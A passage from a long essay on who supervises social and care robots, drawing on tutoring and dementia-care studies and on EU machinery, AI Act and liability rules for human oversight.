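After 25 sessions totalling just over three hours, the robot could tutor without the teacher. It used the same kinds of action at similar moments as it had under supervision, though not equally often. Children with either the supervised or the autonomous robot discovered more correct pairs of animals and food than children with the passive robot. But the differences in their test results were too small to be meaningful. On average, children made 12% of the possible improvement with the passive robot, 11% with the supervised one and 14% with the autonomous one. Senft and colleagues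 point out that they didn't compare the learned behaviour with random or hand-written behaviour, which might have done just as well.

The teacher's workload is the more important result for supervision. Senft and colleagues expected the teacher to accept more suggestions and make fewer corrections over time, but both numbers stayed roughly constant. In the third session, the teacher wrote in a diary, "I'm skipping/cancelling all in order to avoid inappropriate suggestions". Later entries describe growing trust, and the teacher found the job easier with practice, but they still tended to reject good suggestions.

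Senft and colleagues blame the pace of the robot's suggestions, which came so often that the teacher sometimes had no time to assess them properly. A supervisor without enough time can cancel every suggestion, which wastes the robot's learning, or let every suggestion through, which makes the veto worthless. This teacher mostly chose the cautious option of cancelling. Because the study had only one teacher, we don't know how many others would have done the same, or how fatigue from several sessions in a day would have affected their decisions.

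### What language models have changed

DREAM and the Plymouth tutor date from a time when a robot could only choose among actions that somebody had prepared. Robots built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can compose their own sentences. In *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of such robots. They searched for papers in July 2025, so the review doesn't cover the much stronger models that companies have released since. Some of the failures it lists, such as trouble with humour, may therefore be out of date.

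With language models, a robot no longer needs a hidden person to hold a conversation. Wang and colleagues mention a three-year study with people with dementia that moved from Wizard of Oz control to a robot run by a GPT model. Another team replaced the wizard with GPT-3 so that a human actor's expectations would not influence the robot's behaviour. This removes a source of bias, but also a person who was listening to every exchange. A wizard who heard a participant mention chest pains could have fetched help, even if that was not part of the job.

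Some researchers treat the language model as the wizard. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) proposes steps for estimating, before testing with participants, how such a wizard might fail. Thill mentions a related proposal to use language models as "Scarecrows", explicitly temporary stand-ins for abilities that nobody has yet built properly. Thill welcomes the idea but notes, with some irony, that it revives the original purpose of the Wizard of Oz method from the 1980s.

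Wang and colleagues found that Wizard of Oz methods are still common in these studies, partly because researchers don't fully trust the models. In one set-up, an experimenter approves each generated reply before the robot speaks it. This is stricter than the therapist's veto in DREAM because the robot stays silent unless the experimenter approves.

Approving a robot's sentences is also slower than approving its actions. A therapist who sees "next step: wave" understands it immediately, but an experimenter has to read each new sentence and judge how the listener will take it. Miniota and colleagues cite research showing that people in ordinary conversation may reply within about 200 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to read a paragraph. Requiring approval before the robot speaks therefore makes the conversation halting. If the supervisor can object only after the robot speaks, the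 conversation flows, but the person has already heard the sentence.

A reasonable compromise would be to let the robot chat freely about football but require approval for subjects such as medicines or a death in the family. Software would have to recognise those subjects, so the supervisor would again depend on the machine to detect when it needs help, as Waymo's remote assistants do.

Language models have also changed what programmers do. Programmers of older robots could list everything the robot might say, but programmers of language-model robots describe a character and some limits in plain words and can't know in advance exactly what the robot will say. In Kim and colleagues' terms, the language-model robot has more non-deterministic autonomy.

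### The argument that a programmer supervises

Few people would call the author of a robot's software its supervisor, but there is an argument for doing so that relies on Sheridan's own concepts:

1. Teaching the machine what to do is one of the supervisor's functions.
2. Programming a robot is a way of teaching it.
3. Therefore, a robot's programmer is its supervisor.

The first premise comes directly from Sheridan and Hennessy's list of five functions. The second is hard to deny, since Sheridan's 1992 definition of supervisory control, which Goodrich and colleagues quote, describes operators as "intermittently programming" the robot. Goodrich and colleagues also describe "offline teleoperation", in which a non-roboticist, such as a therapist, prepares the robot's behaviour between sessions. A therapist who programs a greeting on Monday evening and uses it with a child on Tuesday is clearly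 supervising the robot, and the programming is part of that supervision.

But the premises show only that a programmer does one of the things a supervisor does, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The author of a cookery book teaches thousands of cooks without supervising them. The therapist is a supervisor partly because of what happens on Tuesday. Sheridan's definition likewise describes people who program the robot and are also "continually receiving information" from it.

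Scholtz's list of the roles people play around robots excludes programming done before a robot starts work. One could object that this rules out programmers as supervisors by definition. It may also leave out the most influential person, since whoever wrote a companion robot's script has decided more about how a resident spends the afternoon than anyone in the building.

The objection is right about influence, but it doesn't show that influence is supervision, and there is good reason to distinguish them. Suppose a programmer has a companion robot ask a resident every morning how her husband is. The question is kind, and for months she enjoys answering it. Then her husband dies one night, and the next morning the robot asks her how he is.

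The programmer may have anticipated a great deal, including with a rule that makes the robot offer music when somebody looks sad. But the programmer doesn't know about the death and won't see her face. A supervisor is supposed to deal with what nobody foresaw, which requires finding out what is happening. Of the five questions that test whether someone is a supervisor, the programmer may well pass the one about authority, and surely means well, but fails the one about knowledge. More programming skill wouldn't change that, but a phone call from the care home would if the programmer could act on it before breakfast.

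If a language model replaced the script, the robot might respond tactfully once the resident told it the news. But she would still have to tell it, and the programmer would still not know that the conversation had taken place.

### When the programmer keeps coming back

A better argument for counting the programmer as a supervisor is that programming no longer ends when the robot starts work. Updates alone don't amount to supervision, but a manufacturer can also collect and study records from its robots before it sends new software. A programmer who works this way instructs the robot intermittently and receives information from it, which seems to satisfy both halves of Sheridan's definition.

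Whether this is supervision depends on how fast the harm develops. Updates would not help the widow on Wednesday morning. But suppose a resident enjoys a robot's company so much that, over several months, they stop going down to lunch with the others. A programmer could act in time, and so would pass the test for this task, if they read the records every fortnight, noticed that the robot's conversations kept running through lunchtime, and had the authority to make it end them at noon.

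A programmer can supervise a social robot through its records only if three conditions are met. Somebody at the company must have the duty to read the records. The records must contain evidence of the problem, and a log of conversations may not include the fact that the resident used to eat with friends. The programmer must also look at this particular robot. A company that studies averages from thousands of homes may improve its product while missing one lonely resident, much as Waymo's managers can improve a fleet without watching individual rides.

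Keeping better records would also require the robot to listen to residents more. To notice that a robot is keeping a resident from lunch, a programmer might need to know when they talk, for how long and perhaps about what. Many residents would find this intrusive, especially when the supervisor is a stranger. A care worker who sees the empty chair in the dining room can notice the same problem without a microphone.

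Updates can also cause problems. A new version may change how a robot speaks in every home on the same night, including homes where the old version worked well. Changes may also come from outside the robot's manufacturer. Many robots in Wang and colleagues' review rely on speech services from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. If one of these companies alters its service, the robot may behave differently even though its own programmer has changed nothing.

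A programmer can still be a supervisor. The Plymouth teacher watched the robot while teaching it and had a button for cancelling its mistakes. A programmer who sits in the room, sees the resident and can stop the robot supervises it in the same way a therapist does. Supervision depends on watching and being able to act, and a programmer at a distance usually can't do either when needed.

### Scoring, retraining and stopping

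Likewise, monitoring a robot does not by itself make an evaluator its supervisor, because monitoring is only one of a supervisor's functions. Evaluators vary a good deal in how much of the rest of the job they do.

A researcher might watch recordings of therapy sessions a week later and note how often the child looked at the robot. In DREAM, several therapists would rate the same recording, which made the ratings more reliable. The researcher may understand the session better than anyone who was there, since a recording can be paused and replayed. But if the robot talked over a child who was trying to speak, the researcher can only note it, because the session is over. For that session, the researcher is an observer in Sterz and colleagues' sense. The findings could still protect the next child if somebody with authority over the robot reads them in time.

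Evaluators have more effect when their scores retrain the robot. DREAM's software learned to classify children's behaviour from examples that therapists had labelled. If the therapists labelled a quiet child as bored, the robot would learn to treat quiet children as bored and try to liven them up. Whoever assigns the labels is therefore teaching the robot, and has much the same claim to be a supervisor as a programmer does. The Plymouth teacher's corrections also retrained the robot, but each one immediately affected the child who was present, whereas a label on a recording can only affect later children.

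The people who score a robot's behaviour often don't decide what earns a good score. Suppose a company pays people to mark each clip of a companion robot "good" if the resident smiles. They apply a rule they didn't choose, and may not know what the company does with their answers. Whoever chose smiles as the measure has set the robot's goal. A different measure, such as how often the resident talks to other residents, would produce a robot that behaves differently. By Scholtz's criterion, the person who designs the scoring scheme has a stronger claim to be the supervisor than the people who apply it, although none of them would notice a resident in distress at the time.

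A researcher who sits in the room to assess the robot, watches the child throughout, and may end the session at any time is a supervisor for that session, whatever the study calls the job. The researcher meets the minimum requirement for authority, can act within seconds, and doesn't have to rely on the robot to report a problem.

In Senft and colleagues' Plymouth study, the teacher and another experimenter were in the room with every child for ethical reasons, including the 25 whose robot nobody corrected. They stayed out of the children's view and acted uninterested. Senft and colleagues don't describe a rule for stopping a session, but if either adult was watching and free to step in, the "autonomous" robot had a supervisor.

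An evaluator with a stop button also has a reason not to use it, because a halted session may be useless as data. A researcher who needs one more child to complete a group may be tempted to wait and see whether the child stops crying. Even a caring researcher can easily believe that the child will settle down in a minute. The research team can reduce the temptation by agreeing beforehand on when to stop, for example as soon as a child asks to leave, and by giving the button to somebody who doesn't need the results.

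## Care workers and the people they care for

The person a robot serves can also supervise it, as people do when they oversee their own insulin pumps. Others can't supervise because of the task, the controls or an illness such as dementia, so care workers usually do it instead. A child who wants to end a session with a robot usually has to persuade an adult to stop it, and many adults in care are in a similar position.

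### Directing an assistive arm

Suppose a woman who can't move her arms eats lunch with a robot arm mounted on her wheelchair. She says which food she wants and when she is ready for it, and the arm's computer works out the movements. She can see the fork, and she can judge whether she has finished chewing more reliably than a camera could detect it. If she can stop the arm with a word or a switch beside her head, she passes every part of the test for a supervisor. Her disability is why she has the arm, but it doesn't affect her ability to decide what the arm should do.

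A robot's design determines whether the person it assists can stop it. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) told people that they could turn off a household robot called Stretch only by flipping its switch. Someone who can't reach that switch needs another way to stop the robot, such as a voice command or an assistant who acts as soon as they speak.

Yang and colleagues wanted to know how much control people want over a robot at home. Their 21 participants watched a video of Stretch and read about four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions about their sense of agency, meaning the feeling of controlling one's actions and their results. A statistical model of the answers gives these values on a scale from 1 to 5:

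| Version of the robot | Who programs or steers it | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | The user | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself after the user has taught it | The user | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself as the manufacturer programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by a professional | The professional | 1.4 |

Involving a third party, whether manufacturer or professional, lowered the score more than the robot's autonomy did. Trust made a large difference, and the last value rises to 2.6 for users who trusted the professional. Of the four robots, the one the user has taught is closest to supervisory control, because the user shows it what to do, lets it work and can take over with a controller. Its score is only middling, but it suggests that people feel more in control of an autonomous robot if they have chosen what it does.

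Participants also ranked the four versions for several household tasks. For watering plants and fetching the post, over 90% of those who stressed the low risk put one of the two autonomous robots first. For feeding the dog or playing a board game with an ill mother, participants most often wanted to steer the robot themselves, and 43% preferred the robot they had taught to the professional's. For making a snack for a child with allergies or fetching their own medication after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer and ranked the fully autonomous robot last.

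These results provide little direct evidence about the woman at lunch. The participants, all aged 18 to 34 and recruited at an American university, judged descriptions without using the robot. Yang and colleagues call for research with physically disabled people. They also cite earlier work closer to her case, in which users of feeding robots wanted to keep control at certain points in the robot's movement.

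In some tasks, the robot served someone other than the user. The snack was for the child and the board game was for the mother, but only the user rated the robots. One participant wanted the robot that "best represents me" to play with the mother. A daughter may feel more in control of such a robot without her mother gaining any control.

### A resident who refuses

Care home residents often meet a robot that somebody else has chosen. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, studied plans for a robot in a Swiss nursing home. It would find residents, remind them of therapy appointments and accompany them to the therapy room. The 23 participants were five residents, eight care workers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they chose from 14 cards the three values that mattered most for each of the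 robot's tasks. There were also two group discussions, and the residents in one of them saw a real robot demonstrate parts of the job.

Every group agreed that a resident may refuse to go to therapy, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try persuasion first. A relative said that it "should motivate but not decide". One therapist said that staff always try at least twice, and doubted that a robot could tell whether another sentence or two might help.

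If the robot leaves when a resident says no, the resident has stopped that task for the day, which is the least authority a person needs to meet the test for a supervisor. The resident with the medication reminder had less authority, since that robot came back ten minutes later. A resident would have more if they could also decide what the robot does tomorrow. The residents in the study wanted this kind of say, for instance over whether the robot should only remind them or also walk with them. One didn't want to interact with it every day.

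Therapists and care workers also wanted the robot to tell them when a resident refused. This can protect the resident, since someone who suddenly refuses a favourite exercise class may be ill. A care worker may also then come and try to change the resident's mind. There is nothing wrong with that, but the resident should know that the robot will report the answer.

### A seal with a hidden switch

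Refusing a robot is harder for a person who has trouble understanding what it is. *The benefits of and barriers to using a social robot PARO* (Hung, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 publications about people with dementia and Paro, a robot seal. Paro's switch is out of sight between its tail fins, and people with dementia did not know how to turn it on or off.

There are good reasons to offer Paro to people. Most of the studies reported benefits such as better mood or less agitation, although many were small. An Australian trial that compared Paro with a plush toy found a modest reduction in the behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia. But in one study, one person in ten refused to interact with Paro, and none of the other studies reported how many refused. Some people became angry, fearful or agitated. Hung and colleagues point out that a resident who likes Paro one day may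 not enjoy it the next.

A resident can refuse the robotic seal without words, by turning away or pushing it off their lap, but then depends on somebody to notice and take it away. Shoesmith and colleagues (2024), in *Using PARO, a robotic seal, to support people living with dementia*, concluded from a small study in inpatient dementia care that sessions should be structured but participant-led, with a skilled facilitator for each person. In such a session, the resident's reactions determine what happens, while the facilitator watches for trouble and can switch the seal off. Together they do a supervisor's job, but this occupies a member of staff for the whole session.

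Taking the robot away can also do harm. Hung and colleagues mention a study that found more depressive symptoms several weeks after Paro was removed. A home that introduces Paro therefore also needs to plan for the end of the trial. Residents who can't operate the switch may still have strong opinions about its removal.

### When the robot watches the person

Some care robots reverse the usual direction of supervision by monitoring a person and reporting to staff. Experience Life's *Pumping Irony* describes robots in Japanese nursing homes that alert care workers when a resident is in danger of falling out of bed.

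The care workers in the Swiss home wanted similar reports on whether the robot had found a resident and whether the resident seemed unwell. Both they and the therapists wanted it to pass on information about residents' conditions. But a resident who pointed to the card marked "trust" expected that "if I tell the robot something, it will remain confidential". The care workers generally agreed, but made an exception for residents' physical and psychological condition, which could cover much of what a resident would want to keep private.

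Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that a robot that detects that a resident is unwell should ask for the resident's consent before telling staff. This lets a resident who feels low keep it private, but an unconscious resident can't consent, so the resident and the home have to agree in advance on the emergencies in which the robot can alert staff without asking.

Zhong and Schmiedel also describe earlier research on a robot that films an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. When the person asked it to stop filming, the medical staff were concerned about dignity and wanted to respect the request immediately. The caregivers saw the observation as necessary to their duties, even if it compromised dignity somewhat. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of the person's joints instead of storing camera data. This is less intrusive, but a person who has asked the robot to stop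 may object to being observed at all.

People may not be able to tell when an assistive robot has stopped observing them, and in that case an off switch gives them little control. In *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2025), a review of how people regard assistive robots, some participants felt that robots were "watching" even when inactive. Some also questioned whether a robot undermined its user's autonomy if outside parties controlled the device and its data.

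Watching a resident through a robot is also different from supervising the robot. If the robot misses a fall, the care worker who relies on it sees the same thing as on a night when nobody fell. To supervise the robot, the care worker has to check occasionally that its reports are accurate, and the resident may be the best person to ask.

Robots can monitor care workers as well as the people they care for. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, quote an international study by Draper and Sorell in which some professional carers worried that a robot might "spy" on them. Others seemed willing to use it to check whether people were keeping to their treatment.

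### The work that robots add

Care workers do most of the supervising that residents can't. *Ethical aspects of the use of social robots* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 248 publications and reports that some authors warn that carers may become supervisors of their technical aids. It also notes that much of this literature is speculative hopes and fears, so observations from homes that have used robots are especially valuable.

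The ethnographer James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home with 37 care staff and 80 residents, whose average age was 89. In AAGE's published conversation *Relatives and Robots*, he describes first observing how the home worked without robots, then following the introduction of the lifting robot Hug, the humanoid Pepper, and Paro. The robots gave care workers more tasks, took some of the skill out of their work and raised costs. Wright says the attempts to introduce them at this home failed.

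In a passage that appears in Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?*, Wright writes that "the care robots themselves required care". Staff had to move, clean and start the robots, explain them to residents repeatedly, monitor them constantly while they ran, and put them away afterwards. Only some of this work was supervision. In Koopman's terms, the care worker was the robot's maintainer as well as its supervisor, and did both jobs while looking after residents.

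Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other Japanese homes that had bought robots, and found substantial evidence that people had largely stopped using them within a few months. He cites a home, described by Hasse in 2013, that reorganised its work because residents with advanced dementia needed closer observation while using Paro.

Some of these problems seem to remain. Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents, ready or not* (2026) describes a visit to a facility where Pepper, a robot its maker no longer produces, was slumped in a corner until someone rebooted it to lead an exercise class. A handler stood beside it and did the same exercises. The handler was well placed to supervise Pepper, but the class still needed a member of staff throughout.

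Other evidence is more favourable. The World Economic Forum's *What we can learn from Japan's adoption of robots* (2021) reports studies suggesting that robots helped reduce staff turnover in long-term care. Experience Life quotes a researcher named Lee, who found that nursing homes with robots tended to have more staff, most clearly when the robots were used for monitoring. Lee suggests that robots may reduce the physical burden on care workers and the demands on their time, which would make a home a better place to work. Another possible explanation is that homes with more money can afford both robots and more staff.

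These findings don't necessarily conflict with Wright's. A bedside monitor that raises an alarm needs much less attention than a humanoid that someone has to fetch, start and accompany. A lifting robot may be worth having even if it saves no time, because it protects care workers' backs. But a home that buys a robot to save working hours should subtract the hours staff will spend watching it.

### What caregivers say about oversight

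Care workers in other countries expect to do this watching. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 people with professional experience in or links to healthcare, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Participants watched videos of four robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people walk. They rated each robot and could answer open questions about its risks and ethics.

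Most participants liked the robots, and average overall ratings ranged from about 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7, depending on the robot and the group. They expected the robot that helps patients into bed to be less useful than the ones that deliver supplies or monitor vital signs. One participant objected that the robot "still has to be watched" while it moves a patient, so a caregiver with many patients could lose time.

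In their written answers, participants often emphasised human oversight and wanted caregivers to remain responsible for decisions about patients' health. Some also feared that staff who rely on a robot for vital signs might stop learning to measure them, or overlook signs that call for human judgment. Losing these skills would weaken supervision, because a nurse who rarely takes a pulse by hand will find it harder to notice that the robot's reading is wrong.

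Attitudes differed little between countries, although American participants wrote more often about safety and accountability, and those in Mexico and Chile about relationships and adapting robots to local conditions. Participants judged videos of hypothetical situations, so the study shows what caregivers expect from robots. Wright's fieldwork is better evidence of what happens when the robots arrive, but both studies indicate that the robots need to be watched.

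### The case for letting the person served set the goals

If care workers do most of the monitoring, it may seem natural for them to decide what the robot is for as well. There is a good argument against this:

1. A care robot's goals affect how the person served spends the day, and that person bears most of the consequences if the goals are wrong.
2. People usually know better than others what they want from their own day.
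3. Choosing a robot's goals doesn't require technical skill or constant attention.
4. Therefore, the person served should have authority over the goals, even if other people monitor the robot.

People often discover that one of a robot's goals was a mistake when they watch it work. A resident who never learns how the robot behaves can't sensibly change its goals.

The people who monitor the robot should report on it to the person it serves. A care worker might tell a resident, "It keeps reminding you about therapy while you're on the phone to your son. Shall we change the time?" The resident can then decide what to do about it. Most of the reporting that staff in the Swiss home wanted would instead send information about the resident to the staff.

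In this arrangement, unlike in Scholtz's care facility, the resident has authority over the robot's goals, while the care worker watches for trouble. Together they can pass the test even if neither could alone, as long as the care worker has time to watch and a duty to act on the resident's decision.

Under this argument, residents have authority over the robot but not over the care home. A resident may tell the robot to stop calling at eight in the morning, but can't make a therapist work at midnight. Residents don't have to use this authority. They can leave the robot's timetable to a care worker and take the decision back later.

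### When someone can't decide

The argument's second step is weakest for people with dementia, who are the majority in many care homes. At the home Wright studied, almost all the residents had some degree of dementia or a significant physical disability. According to Leineweber and colleagues, the literature has not settled who should decide for people with cognitive impairments, or when, if ever, a robot may act without consent to protect someone.

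People with impaired capacity rarely lack it completely, though. A man who can't weigh up the benefits of physiotherapy may still be able to show that he doesn't want a robot in his bedroom. A right to refuse suits such cases because it requires no plan or explanation. If he pushes the robot seal away, the session should end.

A patient's right to refuse can't be unlimited, since someone might refuse a drug they need to survive. In that case, a nurse or doctor who knows the patient should decide whether to try again or do something else. The robot should report the refusal to that person and stop pressing the patient. If it keeps repeating itself until a confused patient gives in, it has overruled them without anyone having decided that it should.

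Advance instructions can cover more than a refusal. While a woman still understands the choice, she can write that she wants no camera in her bathroom, or that the robot may tell the nurses about a fall but not about her conversations. But preferences change, and somebody who once wrote that she would find a toy seal humiliating may now smile whenever she holds one. It seems cruel to take it away because of the document, and equally wrong to force a robot on someone who no longer wants one. For everyday matters like these, staff should use the instructions to decide what to offer first, and the person's present reactions to decide whether to continue.

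A resident can also choose a representative to make decisions when she no longer can. One participant in Londoño and colleagues' survey recommended asking a family member for consent if a patient has dementia. Her own choice of representative matters because relatives have interests of their own. In Zhong and Schmiedel's study, two of the three relatives thought the robot should politely show some authority so that residents would follow its guidance. All three opposed giving it information about the family. These views are reasonable, but the resident may not share them.

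A representative is better placed to set the robot's goals than to monitor it. A niece who visits on Sundays can decide that the robot should play folk songs instead of quiz games. But she won't know if the songs make her uncle cry on a Tuesday night unless the staff notice and call her.

### Safety and shared corridors

Care workers in the Swiss home also objected for safety reasons. Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone after therapy. One didn't want to tell the robot where to go, and another didn't want to burden it. A care worker replied that some residents can't judge the danger, that accidents happen, and that in this situation "safety comes first". Staff also have to search for residents who get lost, which takes time away from everyone else. In Draper and Sorell's focus groups, which Zhong and Schmiedel summarise, older people and carers likewise put autonomy first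 except where safety was at risk.

Zhong and Schmiedel propose a compromise in which the robot negotiates with the resident, accepts the resident's decision to walk alone, and then notifies the staff so that they can step in if necessary. This is better than a robot that blocks the door, but its value depends largely on how the staff respond. If they always escort the resident back, the choice is what Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option, but the message does nothing to prevent a fall if nobody comes.

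A resident and the staff could instead agree on the limits at a calm moment. They might decide that she can walk alone on ordinary days, but the robot will call someone if she has complained of dizziness. Some risk remains, as it does for anyone who walks down a corridor. The care worker's objection is much weaker for a resident who understands the danger and prefers to walk than for one who doesn't understand it.

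A robot in a corridor also affects people who did not ask for it. The Swiss residents accepted that it might overtake them, but they wanted it to pass on their left, adjust its speed and give a signal. A frail person who is startled could fall. Care workers worried about what others might overhear, and one wanted the robot to discuss only trivial topics in the hallway. A resident who enjoys talking to the robot about her operation may therefore have to wait until she is in her room.

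A resident's authority over the robot's goals should extend only to their own room, body, time and information. For shared spaces, the home has to set rules, preferably with the residents, and staff need to be able to enforce them. One resident in the study thought it would be fairer for the robot to help others during a therapy session than to wait for the session to end, but someone who feels unsteady after therapy might want it to stay. Neither can decide for the other, so the home needs a rule that both know before the session begins.

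## Who the law and ethics hold responsible

A care home that sets rules for robots in its corridors needs someone to apply them. If a robot still knocks over a resident and breaks their hip, a care worker may have been watching it, the manager may have had the duty to choose and train that care worker, and the manufacturer may have to pay for the injury. People call all three "responsible" for the robot, so they can easily mistake the person who oversees it for the one who had to arrange the oversight or the one who must answer for the harm.

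### A supervisor who can stop, start and park

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising "autonomous mobile machinery". Such machinery can ensure its own essential safety functions where it travels and works, without an operator's constant involvement. The regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

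The regulation defines the "supervisory function" as "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send limited orders. Where the function is relevant, the manufacturer must build it in, and the machine must not be able to operate while the function is inactive. The device must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and a warning of any present or imminent danger. The only orders it may allow are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state.

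The hospital dispatcher could therefore use this function to halt the supply robot, but would need a different control to send it to another ward. Steering with the joystick would probably make the dispatcher a "driver", the regulation's term for an operator responsible for a machine's movement, including by remote control. Scholtz's supervisor sets a robot's goals, whereas the supervisory function gives only the minimum authority that a supervisor needs. This restriction makes sense for safety, since a distant person with a partial view could easily order a harmful movement. But a care home should not assume that the legal supervisor can decide what the robot is for.

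The function must also accept orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The receptionist with a stop button and no camera would not meet this requirement. In a resident's bedroom, the rule conflicts with privacy, because a care worker elsewhere in the building could stop the medication robot only with a view of the room. A resident who refuses a camera would have to rely on a button on the robot or on someone in the room.

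The regulation covers products, so its penalties apply to manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors. Its definition of a supervisor does not specify who appoints that person. A care home could switch the function on, leave the tablet in a drawer and probably not break this regulation, although it might break national rules on care or workplace safety.

### Who has to appoint the overseer

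The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between two organisations. The "provider", usually the company that develops an AI system, must design it so that people can oversee it. The "deployer", such as a care home that uses the system, must appoint the people who oversee it. Both duties apply only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 14 contains the design duty. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* stresses that oversight has to be possible while the system is running, and not only afterwards. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to:

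- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Under *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Deployers can choose how to organise their staff for this. A home could have one care worker watch the robot in the morning and another in the afternoon, provided both can do the job. A summary in the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must inform people subject to AI-assisted decisions.

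These articles cover much of the test for a supervisor. Training helps with knowledge, and "support" could include enough time to pay attention. But a care home can't give its worker authority that the home itself lacks. If only the manufacturer can change how the robot behaves, the home can at most allow the worker to switch it off.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act will not apply directly to many care robots. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved machinery into a group of products that these articles do not directly cover. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that includes Article 14, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale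 and serious incidents, but they need not reflect Article 26.

If the Commission keeps to that list, the manufacturer of a high-risk care robot will have to make oversight possible, but neither law will require the care home to assign anyone to oversee the robot. This seems to me the most important gap in the European rules for care homes. It may be smaller than it looks, because EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. Staffing duties also fit awkwardly in a law about product design, and national care law could impose them instead.

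### Which robots, and from when

Under the AI Act, a robot's software can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, but working near frail people does not by itself make a robot high-risk. The 2026 amendments narrowed the category of safety components by excluding software whose only purpose is assistance, convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger people. Software that stops a robot before it hits a walking frame is probably a safety component. A program that chats with residents probably isn't, but it might become one if they depend on it to call for help.

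Software can also be high-risk because of its use, and the Act lists emotion recognition as one such use. A robot like the one in DREAM, which classified autistic children's facial expressions, could therefore come under Articles 14 and 26 even though it is also a machine.

The dates below are those in force in December 2026.

| Rules | Care and social robots they may cover | Who has duties | Apply from |
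|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Robots with powered moving parts; the supervisory function is for those that travel by themselves | Manufacturers, importers, distributors | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Robots that recognise emotions | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products other than machinery | Some robots that are medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
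| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Machines with high-risk AI | Mainly manufacturers | By 2 August 2028 |

Older robot models may stay exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules for longer than new ones. If a company sells the first robot of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting those rules until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, so a municipal care home may have to comply before a private one with the same robot.

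Private homes have less protection. The Machinery Regulation excludes many household appliances that other EU product laws cover, and a housework robot such as NEO may be one of them. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a daughter who approves a remote-control session in her father's kitchen would have no duty under Article 26 to appoint a competent overseer. The Machinery Regulation also excludes most motor vehicles, so its definition of a supervisor can't settle the dispute over robotaxi advisers.

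### A safety standard under revision

Manufacturers also follow technical standards, which are voluntary but can help them show that a product meets the law. The main one for care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), from the International Organization for Standardization. It covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. It does not apply to robot toys or to robots used as medical devices, so some companion and therapy robots fall outside it.

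A new edition is due to replace the 2014 edition. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, the final draft covers service robots for personal and commercial use and, like the 2014 edition, excludes medical and industrial robots. One of the three robot types in the 2014 edition carries people, but the draft that ISO circulated in 2024 set no requirements for doing so.

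The final draft of the revised ISO 13482 was awaiting approval in mid-2026. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar by the testing company Intertek, already refers to a 2026 edition, but by early December ISO had not clearly confirmed in public that it had published one. The 2014 edition remains current until ISO publishes the new one.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee objects that the revision offers no limits, test methods or means of enforcement for the complexities of people and robots working together. The complaint about enforcement seems partly misplaced, since standards generally get their force from laws and contracts. The lack of limits and test methods is more serious for a care home, because a buyer who wants to know whether residents can stop a robot in time needs a test to compare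 products.

The engineers' association IEEE approved a separate project on companion robots in June 2026. Its planned recommended practice deals with robots that "inflate expectations, encourage inappropriate attachment, or obscure accountability" (IEEE, 2026). The project is at an early stage, so a care home can't yet ask a manufacturer to follow the practice.

### Who pays for the harm

These rules don't determine who compensates an injured resident. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software. The injured person must show that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Damage can include medically recognised harm to mental health, which matters for companion robots, but not ordinary distress.

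According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act deployer complete operator guide*, a deployer who substantially modifies an AI system can also become liable. This gives a care home a reason not to change the robot's software, even if a change would help its residents. The home may separately be liable for its own or its employees' carelessness under national law, which varies by country.

A care worker can therefore oversee a robot without having a duty to arrange that oversight or pay compensation. The worker can still lose their job or be the person everyone blames.

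### The nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human with limited control over a complex automated system may absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

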